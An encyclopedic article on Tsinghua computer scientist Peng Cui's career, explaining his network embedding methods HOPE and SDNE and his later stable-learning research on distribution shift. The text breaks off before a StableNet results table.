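# Peng Cui: a Tsinghua computer scientist's career, from network embedding to stable learning

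## Education, university posts, collaborators and honours

Peng Cui (崔鹏) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. He is known mainly for two bodies of work. The earlier one, from the mid-2010s, is on network embedding, which turns a network, such as the record of who follows whom on a social media site, into lists of numbers that a program can compute with. His group published two such methods, HOPE and SDNE, in 2016. The later one, which he and his co-authors call stable learning, aims to keep a model's predictions accurate on data unlike the data it was trained on. It borrows from causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to tell causes from mere associations. Since 2024 Cui has also been a co-founder of Stable AI, a company that builds the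 LimiX models for data in tables.

### Study and posts at Tsinghua

Cui received his doctorate from Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology in 2010, according to *Peng Cui 0001*, his entry in the open computer science bibliography dblp. His papers from those years are about video. Of the first two, both from 2007, one is about automatically picking out the segments of surveillance video that deserve attention, and the other is about automatically detecting anomalies while tracking events on screen. The latter paper used a sequential Monte Carlo method, which tracks a moving object by keeping many weighted guesses about its state and updating the weights with each new frame. Papers on sorting human actions into categories without labelled examples, and on tracking several objects at once, followed in 2008 and 2009.

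He began researching social media almost immediately after receiving his degree. His 2011 paper at SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, was about predicting how much influence a given user would have by sharing a given item. Over the next five years he worked on recommendation, how posts spread through networks, and detecting suspicious accounts. Causal terms first appeared in his paper titles in 2017, with a paper on estimating treatment effects from observational data and another called *On Image Classification: Correlation v.s. Causality*.

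The phases overlap a good deal. Cui was still publishing on graph neural networks in 2023, years after stable learning had become his main subject. His biographies show the shift more clearly than his list of papers. CBMI 2017's *Peng Cui*, a speaker page for a workshop on multimedia indexing, lists his interests as network representation learning, social dynamics and human behaviour. In March 2022, a notice of one of his talks on the Chinese technology site 机器之心 listed causal inference and stable learning first and networks second.

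The bibliography site CSAuthors lists at least 251 papers from 2007 to 2024 on its page *Peng Cui*. By October 2025, dblp listed 66 journal articles, 175 conference papers and 81 preprints under his name. These figures overstate the number of separate pieces of research, since many papers appear once as a preprint and again in a conference or journal. Cui is the last author on most of the recent papers, a position that usually goes to the head of the group in this field. Much of the work is therefore that of his students and colleagues under his direction.

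Sources differ on his current academic rank. He was an assistant professor in 2017 and a tenured associate professor by March 2022. In January 2026, Tsinghua University's English staff page, *Peng CUI*, still listed him as "Associate Professor (Tenured)" in the Lab of Media and Network, and the department lists him under its Institute of Human-Computer Interaction and Media Integration. Chinese press reports from 2025 and 2026 use the title 教授, "professor", including 凤凰网's *稳准智能联合清华发布Limix-2* (2026), a news item of 16 September about a new model from his company.

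The press usage is weak evidence for a promotion, because Chinese speakers commonly use 教授 to address associate professors too. The 2022 notice, for example, has 教授 in its heading, but the biography below begins with 副教授, "associate professor". However, universities do not always keep their English pages up to date, and a promotion after January 2026 would make the September title correct, though it would not explain the press reports of 2025. Tenured associate professor is the latest rank that the university itself supports, and it is unclear whether he has since become a full professor.

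### Collaborators

Shiqiang Yang and Lifeng Sun, both of Tsinghua, co-authored all eight papers that dblp lists for Cui up to 2010, and Yang continued to co-author papers with him for more than a decade afterwards. Wenwu Zhu, also of Tsinghua, joined them from 2012 and co-authored both HOPE and SDNE. Christos Faloutsos of Carnegie Mellon University worked with Cui on suspicious behaviour and the growth of social networks. Cui's main senior collaborators on stable learning have been the economist Susan Athey of Stanford University, Bo Li of Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management, and Tong Zhang, then at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who contributed to the theory. Three former students, Kun Kuang (now at Zhejiang University), Zheyan Shen and Xingxuan Zhang, did much of the work on stable learning. Xingxuan Zhang is also the first author of the 2025 paper on LimiX.

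A search for Cui's papers can easily turn up someone else's, because dblp lists nine researchers named Peng Cui, including some at institutes for genomics and mountain hazards. Another, number 0007, also works on machine learning in the same Tsinghua department, at a joint centre with the company Bosch, so the department's name on a paper does not identify its author. Co-authors, subject and the dblp number are better guides. dblp lists HOPE, SDNE, the stable-learning papers and LimiX under number 0001.

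### Honours and professional service

Most of the prizes with a known date come from the years when Cui studied social media. The 2017 speaker page lists the awards but not the winning papers, so the last column below matches each award to Cui's papers at the same conference, as listed in dblp. Where two papers could have won, both appear.

| Year | Honour | Paper, by matching |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Multimodal award, ACM Multimedia Grand Challenge | Probably *Analyzing social media via event facets* |
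| 2013 | Best paper, MultiMedia Modeling conference (MMM) | *Social Visual Image Ranking for Web Image Search* |
| 2014 | Best paper, IEEE conference on multimedia (ICME) | *Find you from your friends*, on predicting where users live |
| 2014 | Finalist for best paper, KDD, the leading data-mining conference | *CatchSync* or *FEMA*, both on patterns of behaviour |
| 2015 | Best student paper, IEEE data-mining conference (ICDM) | *From Micro to Macro*, on how posts spread, or *A General Suspiciousness Metric* |
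| 2015 | ACM China Rising Star Award | To Cui personally, as a young researcher |

Editors also chose his work for the "Best of KDD" special issues of 2014 and 2016, which collect extended versions of the conference's strongest papers.

The biographies disagree on how many best-paper awards he has. The 2022 notice gives five, and Future Forum's *YOSIA——Peng CUI*, an undated profile from a Chinese organisation that promotes science, gives seven. The profile is probably older, because it calls him a senior member of the China Computer Federation (CCF), while the 2022 notice gives the higher grade of distinguished member. The lower total in the later source suggests that the two were counted differently. The table has five paper prizes only if a finalist's place and a challenge award are included. Strictly counted, it has three best-paper prizes, one of them for a student paper. The figure of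 seven needs a list of awards to support it.

By 2022 Cui was also a Senior Member of the IEEE, the engineers' association, and a Distinguished Member of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a grade for members with substantial professional achievements. He is also credited with the young scientist award that the CCF gives jointly with the IEEE Computer Society.

Two other national distinctions are more prestigious but less well documented. An article connected with his company credits Cui with a grant from the National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars, a competitive scheme for established mid-career researchers, and with two second prizes of the National Natural Science Award, a state prize for basic research. Neither distinction appears in the 2017 or 2022 biographies, which may only mean that they came later. The state prize goes to a specific project and a short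 list of people, so the official lists would show which research won and what part Cui had in it. Without that confirmation, both distinctions are best treated as reported, since the company has an interest in its co-founder's reputation.

Cui has been an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, *IEEE Transactions on Big Data* and several other journals. He was also program co-chair of the CIKM 2019 conference on information and knowledge management and the MMM 2020 conference on multimedia.

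### Three ideas behind the research

An embedding is a short list of numbers that stands for an object, such as a person in a network, so that a program can compare objects by arithmetic. Suppose a method gives Ann the list (0.9, 0.1), Ben (0.8, 0.2) and Carla (0.1, 0.9). A common way to compare two lists is the dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. For Ann and Ben this gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and for Ann and Carla 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A program can take the higher figure as a sign that Ann and Ben are close in the network, and perhaps that they know each other even though the data contain no link between them.

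An algorithm chooses these numbers so that the arithmetic reproduces the pattern of links in the real network as closely as possible. A single number need not mean anything a person could name. Practical embeddings often have a hundred numbers or more, still far fewer than the million zeros and ones needed to record all of one person's links in a network of a million members.

A spurious correlation is an association that holds in the training data but not in general. The usual example is a program that learns to recognise dogs from photographs in which most of the dogs stand on grass. If there is grass in 450 of 500 dog pictures but only 50 of 500 cat pictures, the rule "grass means dog, no grass means cat" is right 900 times out of 1,000. A program trained only to maximise its score on these pictures would choose that rule over one based on the animal's shape that is right 850 times.

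In a new collection, half of the dogs and half of the cats are on grass, so the grass rule is right 500 times out of 1,000, no better than chance. If the old proportions are reversed, so that cats are usually the ones on grass, it is right only 100 times. The shape rule is still right about 850 times in both cases, provided that the animals look the same as before.

This change is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The distribution here is how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. If X stands for the features (grass, shape, colour) and Y for the outcome (dog or cat), a shift means that the probabilities P(X, Y) differ between training and use. Some shifts do no damage. The one above would barely affect a model that relies on shape, but a model that relies on grass would fail, and its earlier score would not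 have predicted the failure.

In the abstract of his 2022 talk, Cui made the same point about prediction in general, saying that the models that do best on a given training distribution typically rely on subtle statistical relationships among the features, which can make them more prone to error when the distribution changes. Developers usually test a model on data held out from training, but this does not catch the problem. The held-out pictures come from the same collection, where dogs also tend to appear on grass, so the grass rule scores about 90% on them too.

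## Early work on social media and network embedding

After his 2011 paper on users' influence, Cui worked on forecasting whether a post would break out, meaning that more than a set number of people would share it. In *From Micro to Macro*, Yu, Cui and colleagues (2015) took on the harder task of forecasting, from a post's early spread, how many people would have shared it at any later time. Their data covered ten days of posts on Tencent Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and included 320 million users and 340 million cascades. A cascade is a post and all the reposts that descend from it. Most were tiny, so the team kept only the roughly 590,000 that reached at least five people.

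For each person who has already shared the post, the method forecasts how many of their followers will repost it, then adds up the forecasts. If 30 of Ann's followers have reposted within an hour, and 60% of her reposts normally come in the first hour, the forecast for her is 30 / 0.6 = 50. The method models the timing of reposts with a Weibull distribution, which has one parameter for speed and one for shape. This fitted the Weibo data much better than the simpler exponential curve, with a maximum gap between curve and data of 0.07 compared with 0.27. For users with little history, the model estimates both parameters mainly from their followers' habits. Given the first 15% of a cascade's duration, the forecast was within 20% of the true size at 84.9% of the later time points. This test is somewhat generous, because while a post is still spreading, nobody knows when 15% of its duration has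 passed. The sum also leaves out people who follow none of the early sharers, but this mattered little on Weibo, where a few early sharers with many followers accounted for most of the spread.

*CatchSync*, which Jiang, Cui and colleagues presented at KDD in 2014, detects fake accounts used to sell followers. A seller makes thousands of accounts follow the same customers, so the accounts that a fake follower follows are unusually similar to each other and different from accounts in general. CatchSync measures both signs using only the links between accounts. On a Twitter graph with 42 million accounts and 1.5 billion links, the team found about three million accounts that each followed exactly 20 others from the same group. Five student volunteers labelled 1,000 Twitter accounts, and CatchSync matched their labels 75.1% of the time. SPOT, a detector that uses the text of tweets, matched them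 59.7% of the time, and the two combined matched them 81.3% of the time.

Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because the volunteers found only 173 of the 1,000 accounts suspicious. A rule that cleared every account would have matched their judgments 82.7% of the time. The whole graph provides better evidence. A plot of how many accounts each user follows had a sharp spike at 20, which disappeared when the team removed the accounts CatchSync had flagged. Removing them left the smooth curve typical of social networks, even though CatchSync does not use that curve to flag accounts.

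Both methods depended on features the researchers chose by hand, such as how many posts a user's followers receive or how many followers an account has. A feature that helps detect bought followers may be useless for recommending friends, so a new task tends to need new features. Jiang, Cui and colleagues came closer to a general description in another study of Weibo, in which they computed coordinates for each account from the network's links. Groups of accounts that acted in lockstep stood out as "rays" in a plot of those coordinates. Network embedding goes further by computing one set of coordinates that can serve many tasks.

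### Why a table of links is hard to use

The simplest way to record a network is with an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every member. A cell holds 1 if the row's member links to the column's member and 0 if not. The matrix records every link, and in principle a program could treat each row as a description of one member.

In practice the rows are very long and consist almost entirely of zeros. One Tencent Weibo network that Cui's group used has 1.9 million users and 50.7 million links, so each row has 1.9 million entries, of which an average of about 26 are nonzero. Comparing rows directly reveals little, because the rows of two people who follow none of the same accounts have a dot product of 0, whether the two belong to neighbouring social circles or have no connection at all.

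*A Survey on Network Embedding* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes further difficulties. To answer many questions about a network, such as how far apart two people are, a program must follow a large number of paths. Splitting the work among computers is also awkward, because linked people's data may sit on different machines, which then have to keep exchanging messages. Most learning methods also assume that examples are independent of each other, but the members of a network are connected. Embeddings ease these problems because they represent each member as a separate list of numbers, which a program can store on any machine and pass to a standard learning method.

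### HOPE: two vectors for each node

HOPE (High-Order Proximity preserved Embedding) is for directed networks, in which one user can follow another without being followed back. It relies on what Ou, Cui and colleagues call asymmetric transitivity in *Asymmetric Transitivity Preserving Graph Embedding*. If A links to B and B links to C, then a link from A to C is more likely, but a link from C to A is not. They checked this on Tencent Weibo and on a network of citations between academic papers. In both, the more two-step paths led from one node to another, the more often the first node also linked directly to the second.

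An embedding with one vector (list of numbers) per node has trouble with this, because a dot product is the same in either order. HOPE therefore gives each node a source vector, for its role as the sender of links, and a target vector, for its role as the receiver. The dot product of A's source vector and C's target vector stands for the tie from A to C, and the tie from C to A uses the other two vectors. HOPE chooses all the vectors together so as to

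minimise ‖S − UₛUₜᵀ‖²

Here S is a table whose entry Sᵢⱼ is the similarity from node i to node j. The rows of Uₛ are the source vectors and the rows of Uₜ are the target vectors, so the product UₛUₜᵀ contains every source–target dot product. The double bars stand for the sum of squared differences over all cells.

For S the team mainly used the Katz index, which counts every path from one node to another and gives longer paths less weight:

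S = βA + β²A² + β³A³ + … = (I − βA)⁻¹βA

A is the adjacency matrix, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and the entries of A² and A³ count the paths of two and three steps. Each step multiplies a path's weight by the decay β. In a network with loops, the sum grows without limit unless β is below 1 divided by the spectral radius, the size of A's largest eigenvalue, which measures how fast the number of paths grows with their length. The preprint mistakenly gives the limit as the spectral radius itself. The team's sample code, *HOPE*, sets β to half the correct limit by default.

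Take three nodes with links from A to B and from B to C, and a decay of 0.5. The similarity is 0.5 from A to B and from B to C. From A to C it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the only path has two steps. From C to A it is 0, because there is no path. With a single vector per node, the products for A–C and C–A have to be equal, and the best compromise between 0.25 and 0 is 0.125 for both, which is wrong in each direction. With two vectors per node an exact answer exists:

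| Node | Source vector | Target vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.25) | (0, 0) |
| B | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| C | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The product of A's source vector and C's target vector is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, while the product of C's source vector and any target vector is 0. HOPE would produce vectors with different entries but the same products.

If the table already exists, a long-known method called singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the best vectors. It splits the table into layers, each the product of one column and one row, and ranks them by size. Keeping the K largest layers gives the best fit for vectors of K numbers, and the squared error is the sum of the squared sizes of the layers left out. In the three-node example, the sizes are about 0.64 and 0.39, so vectors of one number would miss 0.39² / (0.64² + 0.39²), or 27%, of the squared total.

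S is hard to compute directly. For the Weibo network it would have 3.8 trillion cells, and far fewer of them would be empty than in A, since even a long path gives a pair of nodes some similarity. The matrix inversion in the Katz formula also takes time that grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Ou and colleagues avoided building S by writing it as a quotient of two mostly empty tables, I − βA and βA. They then applied a generalized SVD, which finds the layers of a quotient from its two parts. Their solver only has to multiply these tables by narrow ones with K columns. For a given K and number of rounds, its running time grows in proportion to the number of links.

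The same technique works for several other similarity measures. One is rooted PageRank, the chance that a random walker who keeps returning to node i is at node j. Another counts the nodes that lie between i and j.

The team tested HOPE on artificial networks of about 10,000 nodes, on the citation network, and on parts of Twitter and Tencent Weibo. For the artificial and citation networks, they could compute the full similarity matrix S and check how closely HOPE approximated it. HOPE's error on the Katz index was about a tenth of the error of PPE, an earlier method that fits only the similarities to a sample of landmark nodes.

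In the recommendation test, they hid a fifth of the links made by each of 1,000 users and had each method rank the accounts the user was most likely to follow. The methods used for comparison included DeepWalk, which gives similar vectors to nodes that occur close together on random walks through the network, and LINE, which learns vectors from either direct links or shared neighbours. Two others involved no learning. One counted common neighbours, and the other, the Adamic–Adar score, also counted them but gave less weight to those with many links. The table shows mean average precision for the top ten suggestions, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the correct accounts come early in the list.

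| Method | Tencent Weibo | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| HOPE | 0.2295 | 0.1000 |
| Common neighbours | 0.1217 | 0.0394 |
| Adamic–Adar | 0.1173 | 0.0455 |
| PPE | 0.0928 | 0.0061 |
| DeepWalk | 0.0635 | 0.0006 |
| LINE (shared neighbours) | 0.0510 | 0.0044 |
| LINE (direct links) | 0 | 0.0209 |

HOPE's lead is large, but the two counts came next, ahead of every other embedding on both networks. This suggests that HOPE gained more from using directed paths, as the counts also do, than from embedding itself. The lead also depends on the length of the list. For the top 100 suggestions on Weibo, HOPE scored 0.169 and Adamic–Adar 0.156. These results are from 2016 and do not show how HOPE would compare with a current system.

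### SDNE: an autoencoder with two losses

HOPE is a linear method, and the HOPE paper named a non-linear model as the next step. SDNE (Structural Deep Network Embedding), which Cui and Zhu presented with Daixin Wang at the same conference, was already non-linear, though they did not design it for directed networks. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The input for each node is its row of the adjacency matrix. An encoder with several layers turns the row into a short vector, and a decoder tries to rebuild the row from that vector. After training, the short vector is the node's embedding. *Deep Learning for Learning Graph Representations* (Zhu, Wang and Cui, 2020) describes the method in detail.

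One loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce, deals with shared neighbours. Two people who know the same people have similar rows, so the encoder tends to give them similar embeddings even if they are not linked to each other. The loss compares each row xᵢ with its reconstruction x̂ᵢ:

L₂ = Σᵢ ‖(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ) ⊙ bᵢ‖²

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The weight in bᵢ is 1 where there is no link and a larger number β where there is one. (This β has nothing to do with the Katz decay.)

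The extra weight is necessary because nearly all the entries are zeros. Suppose someone has 10 links in a network of 1,000 people. An autoencoder that outputs only zeros makes 10 errors. A better one finds all 10 links but also predicts 30 that are not in the data, so it makes 30 errors. Without weights, the first autoencoder has the lower loss, 10 against 30. With β = 10, each missed link adds 10² = 100 to the loss, so the first autoencoder's loss rises to 1,000 while the second's stays at 30.

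An observed link is also good evidence that two people are connected, while a missing link is only weak evidence that they are not, since they may know each other without having linked their accounts. A model that reproduced every zero in the data would therefore reproduce these gaps in the record too.

The other loss deals with direct links:

L₁ = Σᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²

Here yᵢ is the embedding of node i, and sᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between i and j, or 0 if there is none. The loss grows when linked nodes lie far apart. The idea comes from Laplacian eigenmaps, an older method for reducing data to a few dimensions. Minimising L₁ alone could give every node the same embedding, since that makes the loss zero. Reconstruction prevents this, because a decoder cannot rebuild different rows from identical vectors. SDNE minimises L₂ + αL₁ plus a penalty on large weights, where α sets the balance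 between the two losses.

The team tested SDNE on three social networks (BlogCatalog, Flickr and YouTube), a network from physics papers on general relativity, and one they built from newsgroup texts. They compared it with DeepWalk, LINE, Laplacian eigenmaps and GraRep, which factorizes tables of paths of several lengths. SDNE rebuilt the original networks significantly better than these methods and was also better at predicting links, assigning labels to nodes and drawing the network. The reconstruction result is the least surprising, since an autoencoder is trained to rebuild rows. Cui and colleagues warn in their survey that a method can fit the observed links and zeros closely and still fail to predict unseen links. The tests on links and labels are therefore better evidence for SDNE than the reconstruction test.

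### The survey, and the move to graph neural networks

Cui wrote the survey with Xiao Wang, Jian Pei and Wenwu Zhu. It first appeared in 2017, and the journal version, Cui and colleagues (2019), came out in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*. The survey sorts methods mainly by the information they preserve. Some, such as HOPE and SDNE, use only the network's structure and properties. Others add side information, such as the text of the papers in a citation network or the types of nodes. A third group uses examples with known answers to learn an embedding for one task, such as forecasting cascades. The survey also distinguishes methods that factorize a matrix (HOPE), take random walks (DeepWalk) or train deep neural networks (SDNE).

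In their survey of network embedding, Cui and colleagues argued that it differs from older graph embedding in purpose. The older methods mostly began with ordinary data, such as images, and built a graph by joining similar items, so the similarities were known from the start. In a social network, the similarities aren't given, and which ones matter depends on the task. Cui and colleagues therefore wanted methods that support inference, such as predicting unseen links, as well as reconstruction. They also observed that researchers had done little work on properties like asymmetric transitivity. Several of the methods they surveyed were their own.

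HOPE and SDNE had limits that became more important as applications grew. HOPE produces vectors only for the nodes in the table it factorizes, so adding a node requires another factorization or some added approximation. SDNE can embed a new node by passing its links through the trained encoder, but as Zhu and colleagues note, this fails if the node has no links to existing ones. SDNE's size is also a problem, because its input has one entry per node. With a million nodes, a first layer of 1,000 units has a billion weights.

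Both methods also ignore information about the nodes themselves, such as a user's age or the words in a paper. Other researchers were adding this information by 2017, but the 2018 paper *Integrative Network Embedding via Deep Joint Reconstruction* criticised existing methods for not using it fully or combining it well with the links.

Graph neural networks, which spread quickly from about 2017, dealt with much of this in one design. Each node starts with a vector of its own attributes. Each layer combines that vector with those of the node's neighbours, often by averaging, then multiplies the result by learned weights and applies a non-linear function. After two layers, a node's vector also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. For example, suppose the only attribute is the number of posts a person writes each day. If Ann writes 4 and her two friends write 6 and 8, the average of the three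 is 6, and the learned weights determine how that 6 affects the prediction for Ann.

In a graph neural network, all nodes share the same weights, so the number of weights depends on the number of attributes and not on the size of the network. The model can compute a vector for a new node without retraining, using only the node's own attributes if it has no links. Developers can also train the whole model directly for a task, whereas HOPE and SDNE first produce a general embedding that a separate program then uses for the task. Graph neural networks therefore replaced network embedding for many uses where nodes have informative attributes, and Cui's group moved to them too.

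Graph neural networks have less of an advantage when links are the only data available. They also do not automatically preserve the direction of links, since a layer that simply averages over neighbours treats a follower and a followed account alike. For this reason, interest continued in asymmetric transitivity, the regularity behind HOPE. *ATP*, a method from 2019, applies it to question-and-answer sites, where the difficulty of questions and the expertise of users follow the same one-way pattern.

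## The turn to stable learning

While graph neural networks were replacing HOPE and SDNE, Cui's group took up a different problem, the failure of models when the data change. In *On Image Classification*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017) described a program meant to recognise a dog in snow even if most of the dogs in its training pictures stood on grass. They published a revised version in 2018 as *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*. In *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), including Cui, Athey and Li, extended the idea from images to prediction in general.

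In both papers, Cui and his co-authors wanted to train a model on one dataset and have it predict well on data that nobody had seen. Most existing methods for correcting a distribution shift required knowing what the test data would look like. Others looked for patterns that held across several training datasets, which worked only if those datasets were varied enough. Kuang and colleagues had in mind uses such as online prediction, where conditions can change faster than developers can retrain a model. The abstract of *Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, a 2019 ICML tutorial, adds the aim of making models easier to interpret.

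### Every feature as a treatment

The method comes from studies of treatments. Suppose people who took a drug are younger on average than those who did not. Comparing the two groups' health directly then mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age. Researchers can give more weight to the older patients in the treated group, and less to the younger ones, until the two groups match in age. If age was the only relevant difference, any remaining difference in health is due to the drug.

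In a drug study, researchers know which variable is the treatment. In a photograph, nobody knows in advance which of many visual features matter. Shen and colleagues therefore took each feature in turn as the treatment and looked for a single set of image weights that would balance all the other features every time. The weights minimise

Σⱼ ‖ m₋ⱼ(with j) − m₋ⱼ(without j) ‖²

Here m₋ⱼ is the list of weighted averages of all features except j, first over the images that have feature j and then over those that lack it.

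Take 100 images and two features, a dog shape and grass:

| Image contains | Images | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog shape and grass | 40 | 0.625 | 25 |
| Neither | 40 | 0.625 | 25 |
| Dog shape only | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Grass only | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |

Without weights, grass appears in 80% of the images with a dog shape and 20% of the others, so the sum above is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Each weight in the table is the share a group would have if the features were independent, divided by its actual share: 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 and 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5. With these weights, grass appears in half of the images with a dog shape and half of the others, and the sum is 0. If the images with a dog shape are the dogs, the rule "grass means dog" is right for 80 of the 100 images before weighting and for 50 afterwards, so training on the weighted images no longer favors the rule.

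The weighting reduces the effective sample size, because a few images now have large weights. The usual measure is (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 100² / 156.25 = 64, so the weighted images are roughly equivalent to 64 images of equal weight.

Weighting isn't always necessary. Given enough data, a model that can express the true relationship will learn to ignore grass, because the dog's shape already explains the label. Problems arise when the model is too simple. Suppose house prices jump only when a house has both a garden and a river view. A model that adds one amount for the garden and another for the view cannot represent the jump. If the owners of such houses tend to install burglar alarms, the model will attribute part of the jump to the alarms, and its predictions will be wrong in a town where those owners don't install them. In *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, Yu, Cui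 and colleagues (2022) had to build this kind of mismatch between the model and the true relationship into their simulations, because ordinary regression would otherwise have found the right features on its own.

For the first test on photographs, Shen and colleagues collected Flickr images in ten categories, each in five contexts. Dogs, for example, appeared on grass, on a beach, in a car, in the sea and in snow. They trained on three contexts, with two thirds of the training images from one of them, and tested on a context not used in training. Their method had the highest accuracy in nine of the ten categories. Its lead was largest for dogs, where it reached 72.7% and the best of the other methods reached 58.6%. In the other nine categories, its accuracy ranged from 2.7 points below the best other method to 5.2 points above it.

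Kuang and colleagues judged a model by its average error across many environments and by how much its error varied between them. Their main assumption was that some features have the same relationship to the outcome everywhere, and that the rest add no information about the outcome once those are known. They also assumed overlap, meaning that every combination of feature values can occur, which they called a strong assumption. Their simulations had at least 20 yes-or-no features, which gives over a million combinations, but at most 4,000 training examples, so exact balance was impossible. They instead sought approximate balance after compressing the features with an autoencoder, the type of network used in SDNE. Their method's errors were lower and varied less than those of logistic regression, even in a simulation that violated the main assumption.

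### What the theory proves

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, worked out when such weighting succeeds. They deal with covariate shift, in which the features change in frequency but their relationship to the outcome does not:

P_test(X, Y) = P_test(X) · P_train(Y | X)

In the dog example, dogs may appear on grass less often, but an image with a given shape and background is as likely as before to show a dog. The theory also requires that every combination of feature values have some chance of occurring in training.

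The central concept is the minimal stable variable set, the smallest set of features S for which E[Y | S] = E[Y | X], meaning that the average outcome Y is the same given S as given all the features X. Xu and colleagues prove that exactly one such set exists under their assumptions, and that it is the smallest set that allows the best possible predictions on the test data. In their analysis of linear regression on weighted data, every feature outside the set gets a coefficient of zero if the data are unlimited and the weights make all features fully independent, even if the true relationship is not linear.

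The guarantee for features inside the set is weaker. For each of them, at least one suitable weighting gives a nonzero coefficient, but others may not. If Y = S² and the weighted values of S are symmetric around zero, the best-fitting straight line is flat, so the regression does not detect S. Xu and colleagues consider such cases very rare.

With limited data, the squared error in the coefficients has one part that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples and another that depends on the error in the weights. More data therefore help only if the weights also become accurate. The theory covers regression with squared error and yes-or-no classification, but not classification with many classes, which most image recognition involves.

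Stable features are less closely tied to causes than the early papers suggest. Xu and colleagues equate the stable set with the direct causes only when the outcome is a function of some of the features plus noise unrelated to any of them. In other cases, the set can include effects. A positive flu test is an effect of flu, but it belongs in the set because it helps predict who is ill whatever the other features are. The set can also leave out a real cause. For example, a fertiliser that makes harvests more variable without changing their average does not alter E[Y | X]. Weights also cannot balance an unmeasured common cause, and Kuang and colleagues explicitly assume that there is none. They also concede that "causal" may be the wrong word in some applications. For example, whiskers are a stable feature of cats, but they do not cause a picture to show a cat.

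### The cost in data

The drop from 100 images to 64 in the example is mild. With many strongly correlated features, the sample may shrink far more, and the coefficients then vary widely from one dataset to the next. Much of this loss is avoidable because a program doesn't need to separate stable features from each other. For example, a dog's nose and ears always appear together, and the program can safely use both.

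Yu and colleagues measured the damage in simulations where the correlation between stable features was 0.9. DWR, an earlier method from the group that removes linear correlations between every pair of features, sometimes cut the effective sample to a tenth of the original. Their new method is sparse variable independence (SVI). The table shows errors across test environments after training on 1,000 examples.

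| Method | Average error | Spread | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.435 | 0.084 | 0.572 |
| DWR | 0.586 | 0.043 | 0.676 |
| SVI | 0.356 | 0.020 | 0.415 |

DWR's errors varied less across environments than those of ordinary regression, but they were consistently high, and larger both on average and in the worst environment. With 2,000 examples, its average error was about the same as ordinary regression's. Xu and colleagues had obtained much better results for DWR, but with 10,000 examples and correlations of only about 0.24 between neighbouring stable features. Together, the studies suggest that plain reweighting needs either a lot of data or weakly correlated features.

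SVI alternates between weighting the data and estimating the probability μ that each feature is stable. It then multiplies the penalty on the correlation between features i and j by (1 − μᵢμⱼ)². If both features have a probability of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.19², or about 0.04, so the method barely penalizes their correlation. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the multiplier is 0.91², or about 0.83, so most of the penalty remains. Yu and colleagues tested SVI on real data by training on houses built in one period and predicting the prices of houses from five others. SVI did better than the older methods in four of the five.

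SVI is slow because each round depends on the last, and it needs the outcomes to choose the weights. In *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed the simpler remedy of learning the weights several times from different random starting points and averaging the results. The runs can differ because many sets of weights give the same balance. In the table of 100 images, one run might give half of the 40 dog-and-grass images a weight of 1.25 and the rest 0, and do the same with the 40 that have neither feature. This makes the features independent, but the effective sample is only 53. Another run might choose the opposite halves. Averaging the two runs gives all 80 images a weight of 0.625 and brings the effective sample back to 64.

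It cannot bring it back to 100, since the rare images still count four times as much as the common ones. The theory has the same limit. Yu and colleagues split the expected error in the weights after K runs into three parts:

error = bias² + variance / K + covariance × (K − 1) / K

Averaging reduces the variance term but does not change the bias, and it helps less if the runs are similar. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the researchers found that averaging improved the existing methods they combined it with.

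### StableNet: reweighting inside a deep network

The methods so far start from a fixed list of features. A deep network learns its own features from pixels, and they can depend on each other in ways that correlation does not detect. Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chances, and let y = x². The correlation between x and y is zero, although x determines y completely. StableNet, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, deals with this by passing each feature through random Fourier features, which are functions of the form

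h(x) = √2 cos(ωx + φ)

where the program draws ω from a standard normal distribution and φ evenly between 0 and 2π. With ω = 1 and φ = 0, h(x) and h(y) have a covariance of about 0.09, so the hidden dependence becomes visible. A single function can miss a dependence, so StableNet compares several for each feature. Zhang and colleagues found five sufficient in practice.

Training then repeats these steps:

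1. The network turns each image into a list of features.
2. The program applies the random functions to every feature and computes the covariances between the results for each pair of features.
3. It adjusts the image weights to make the sum of the squared covariances as small as possible, keeping the weights positive and their average at 1.
4. It trains the network on the weighted images, which changes the features, so the weights need adjusting again.

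Networks learn from small batches of images, and balancing each batch separately would give the images erratic weights. StableNet therefore keeps running averages of features and image weights from earlier batches and balances each new batch together with them. After training, the network makes predictions without weighting images.

Zhang and colleagues tested four conditions. In the "classic" condition, the training images come in similar numbers from several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. In the "unbalanced" condition, most come from a single source. In the "flexible" condition, different classes have different contexts, such as birds in trees and fish in water. In the "adversarial" condition, a background paired with one digit in training is paired with a different digit in testing. The table gives accuracy in per cent as of 2021. The plain network has the same design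 as StableNet but no weighting, and the last column shows the best result among the other specialised methods.

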